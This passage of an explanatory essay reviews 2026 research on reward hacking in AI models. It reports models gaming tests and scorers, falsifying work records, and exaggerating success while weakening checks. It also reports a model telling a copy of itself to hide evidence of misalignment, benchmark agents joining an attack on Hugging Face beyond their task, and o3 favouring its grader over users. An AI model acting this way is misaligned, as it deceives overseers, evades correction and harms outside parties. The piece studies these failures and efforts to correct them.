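The researchers then gave the model ordinary preference training on prompts that resembled chat conversations. This removed the misconduct from casual chats but not from more complex tasks, according to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superhuman AI. This result is the most relevant to the 2017 method. Feedback corrected the behavior in the kind of situation where the model received it, much as the Atari judges removed exploits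 that appeared in their clips. Safety training on a wider range of situations worked better.

Another remedy, called inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. This reduced the other misconduct by 75% to 90%, although the model kept cheating at the coding tasks. Rogero notes that researchers do not have a good understanding of why it works and have found gaps in the protection.

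The tests rewarded the same cheating with or without the extra instruction, so the reward alone cannot explain the difference. Plausibly, the model had learned from human text to associate knowingly breaking rules with having a dishonest character, and permission to cheat would weaken that association. If this is right, the human prior helped cheating on tests generalize into broader misbehavior. An agent trained from scratch would lack the association, so it might not generalize from cheating in this way, but developers also could not limit the damage by telling it that cheating was allowed.

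The experiment shows that such a change can happen, but not how often it happens in normal training, because the researchers gave the model knowledge of the cheats and chose tasks on which the cheats would work.

### A score that depends on how evaluators count cheating

METR, which tests AI systems independently of their developers, summarizes a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June, METR (2026) reported that it could not obtain a reliable time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated too often. The detected cheating rate was higher than for any public model METR had tested with the same standard software.

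| How METR counted attempts that involved cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several long tasks, which is why the interval in the second row is so wide. METR counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited faults in the test environment or used a strategy that the task disallowed. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

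Programs scored these tasks, but METR was evaluating the model, not training it, so the model received no reward for cheating. The model may have learned to cheat in earlier training that rewarded similar behavior, but METR's evaluation cannot establish that. METR also believes that the prompts and the wording of the tasks affect how often models cheat.

Instructions have limited influence, though. Rogero reproduces results from a 2025 METR test in which the original prompt led to reward hacking in 80% of runs. Adding "Please do not reward hack" reduced this to 70%. When the prompt instead asked for only the methods that the task's designer had probably intended, the rate was 95%. The cheating is therefore hard to blame entirely on models misunderstanding what people wanted.

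METR also reports behavior aimed at overseers instead of test programs. OpenAI had told METR of incidents that included the model trying to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. METR found it reassuring that such faults were fairly obvious and that OpenAI had detected and disclosed them, since this suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR would be more worried by a future model with far fewer visible faults, because it might have learned to evade detection. Byrnes has the same concern about developers who train away each failure they can see.

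OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but it warns readers against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Agents that tried to work out how they would be scored

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity benchmark. It meant to isolate them from one another, but about 1,200 began communicating, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the agents' messages and written reasoning to find out why.

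Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in information about the benchmark's scorer or access to it. Around 60% were mainly looking for this, while roughly 30% were mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. These percentages are rough because an AI system classified the agents and the investigators did not have time to check its work closely.

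The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the way the task requires. This gave the agents a strong reason to look for another way to pass, although the instructions stated that no other approach would count. Agents with impossible tasks could report failure or try to fool the scorer, and many put great effort into trying to fool it.

The agents were also wrong about the scorer. After reading a paper about the benchmark, they concluded that an AI system would read the record of their work and disqualify any answer they had obtained improperly. OpenAI used no such check, so they were trying to satisfy a judge that did not exist. The simulated robot hand of 2017, by contrast, fooled its judges without representing them. An agent that forms a theory of how it will be judged can act on that theory before any reward has taught it to. Byrnes's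 argument about foreseeable correction depends on this ability.

Many agents explored ways to falsify records of their own work. In every case the investigators saw, the agents' stated purpose was to trick the automated scorer, not a person. These cases are therefore poor evidence about whether models are inclined to deceive human judges. However, a falsified record would also mislead a person who relied on it.

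Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to learn something about the scorer that might help the others, which a simple desire for reward does not explain. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate, which could account for this. The investigation did not cover how the behavior arose in training, so it does not show how much came from reinforcement learning and how much from human text.

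### Cases closer to human judgment

An episode at OpenAI resembles the 2017 setup more closely, because a learned reward model supplied the reward. Rogero recounts that OpenAI had built the reward model to give ChatGPT a "nerdy" personality, but it happened to score answers higher when they mentioned goblins, gremlins and similar creatures. Models trained on it learned to mention them, and OpenAI then trained new models on those models' answers, which spread the habit further. The error was easy to see, like the "pls halp" that filled the summaries of Stiennon and colleagues.

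Errors that users cannot easily see are more worrying. Transluce, a research organization, examined records of real programming sessions for cases where models exaggerated how well they had done a task or weakened the processes meant to check their work. Rogero reports that Transluce found high rates of both, and that nearly 2% of the sessions contained flagrant or highly consequential cases. A user who believes a model's false claim of success might well rate the work highly. But the records do not show whether human approval, automatic tests or something else in training had encouraged this behavior.

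### Failures that further training reduced

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence that developers can train misconduct out of language models. In the study, AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten known failures, including deception, flattering agreement with a user's mistakes, power seeking and reward hacking.

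For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours:

1. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper describing it.
2. A monitoring system checked the code. It rejected methods that used test data or copied the behavior of a stronger model.
3. The agent trained a small language model, of two to seven billion parameters, for about 30 minutes on a single processor.
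4. A separate program scored the result on three to five safety tests, and all five agents could see the score and build on it.

A method's score on each test was the share of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score that the method closed, a measure similar to the one Burns and colleagues used. The agents had to maximize the geometric mean of these shares, which penalizes neglecting any one test. Shares of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 give a mean of 0.43, and replacing the 0.2 with zero makes the mean zero. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

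For each of the ten failures, the leading method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further checks still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and almost always reduced the failure in simulated conversations designed to provoke it. On deception, the agents' best method closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for ideas from human researchers, according to a summary by Anthropic. That comparison favors the agents because the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

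In a more demanding trial, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% for alignment on simulated conversations. The released model, which received Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The early version had already been trained on some alignment-related data, so its score was not due to the 2,400 examples alone.

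These results count against the idea that misconduct in a trained model generally cannot be corrected. They do not answer the question raised by longer reinforcement learning, because Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Their methods also require a test for the failure they are meant to correct. The study was first titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and the revised title limits the claim to failures that are already well characterized.

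The repairs also drew on what the models had learned from human text. About 74% of the proposed methods used answers the small model had written itself. Nearly all the methods for reducing flattery, for example, trained the model on its own answers that disagreed with the user. This works because a pretrained model already produces some honest answers. An agent trained from scratch would have to discover the desired behavior by trial and error before anyone could reinforce it.

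Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%) by AI agents doing research. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods the study reports came from an attempt that involved cheating.

A comparison by the security company Gray Swan, published in December 2026, also found low rates of reward hacking in some heavily trained models. According to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra engaged in reward hacking in 0.8% of cases across 25 scenarios, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. The rate was 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan funds its public assessments itself, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*.

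All four developers use reinforcement learning, so the method does not always lead to frequent cheating. Differences in training evidently matter a great deal, but the scores do not show which ones. A set of 25 scenarios can also miss a lot. In an assessment of security incidents involving its own models, Anthropic admits that its pre-release tests had not led it to expect misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for the behavior, but says that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance.

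### What else changed along with the training

Newer models differ from older ones in more than the amount of reinforcement learning they received. They are more capable, work for hours or days with little supervision, and have tools to act on other computers. A chatbot that could only answer questions could not have joined an attack on a company, even if it had been inclined to. The lack of such incidents a few years ago is therefore no evidence that older models had better aims.

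Greater capability does not have a consistent effect on cheating either. Rogero compares several studies of programming agents. One by the software company Cursor found that more capable models generally cheat more, except among OpenAI's GPT models. *ImpossibleBench* found the same pattern, except among Claude models, while *SpecBench* found less cheating in more capable models. Pan and colleagues held the task and the reward fixed in their traffic simulations, so they could isolate the effect of network size, but comparisons between commercial models lack this control.

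On a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman, reinforcement learning after pretraining was associated with more reward hacking, but models that behaved well on standard tasks also sometimes started cheating on harder versions. Cheating could therefore rise simply because developers give stronger models harder work. Rogero points out that a model can exploit a flawed measure without any reinforcement learning. In one medical study, a network trained on labeled chest scans learned to recognize which hospital a scan came from, because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients.

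Following a single model through its training avoids some of these problems. Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, did this with OpenAI's o3. They trained it to hold particular beliefs about what users and developers preferred and what the grading program rewarded, then tested what it did when these conflicted. According to Rogero, o3 strongly favored the grader, and did so more as training progressed. This is the most direct sign that more reinforcement learning can shift a model from following people's wishes towards pursuing its score. But a model also gets more skilled during training, including at working out what a grader rewards, so even this comparison changes two things at once.

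None of these studies varied the human prior while holding everything else fixed. The amount of reinforcement learning is a poor proxy for how much of that prior remains, because long training may replace human habits or may mostly select among them. If Byrnes's guess about the difficult proof is roughly right, most of a language model's competence still comes from human text even after heavy reinforcement learning. Researchers could better separate the two possibilities by training copies of one pretrained model with the same tasks and grader, keeping some copies close to their starting behavior and letting others move away. They could then compare copies that had reached equal skill. If the copies that had moved furthest also cheated most, the loss of human habits would be a more likely cause of the cheating, although every copy would still have started from human text.
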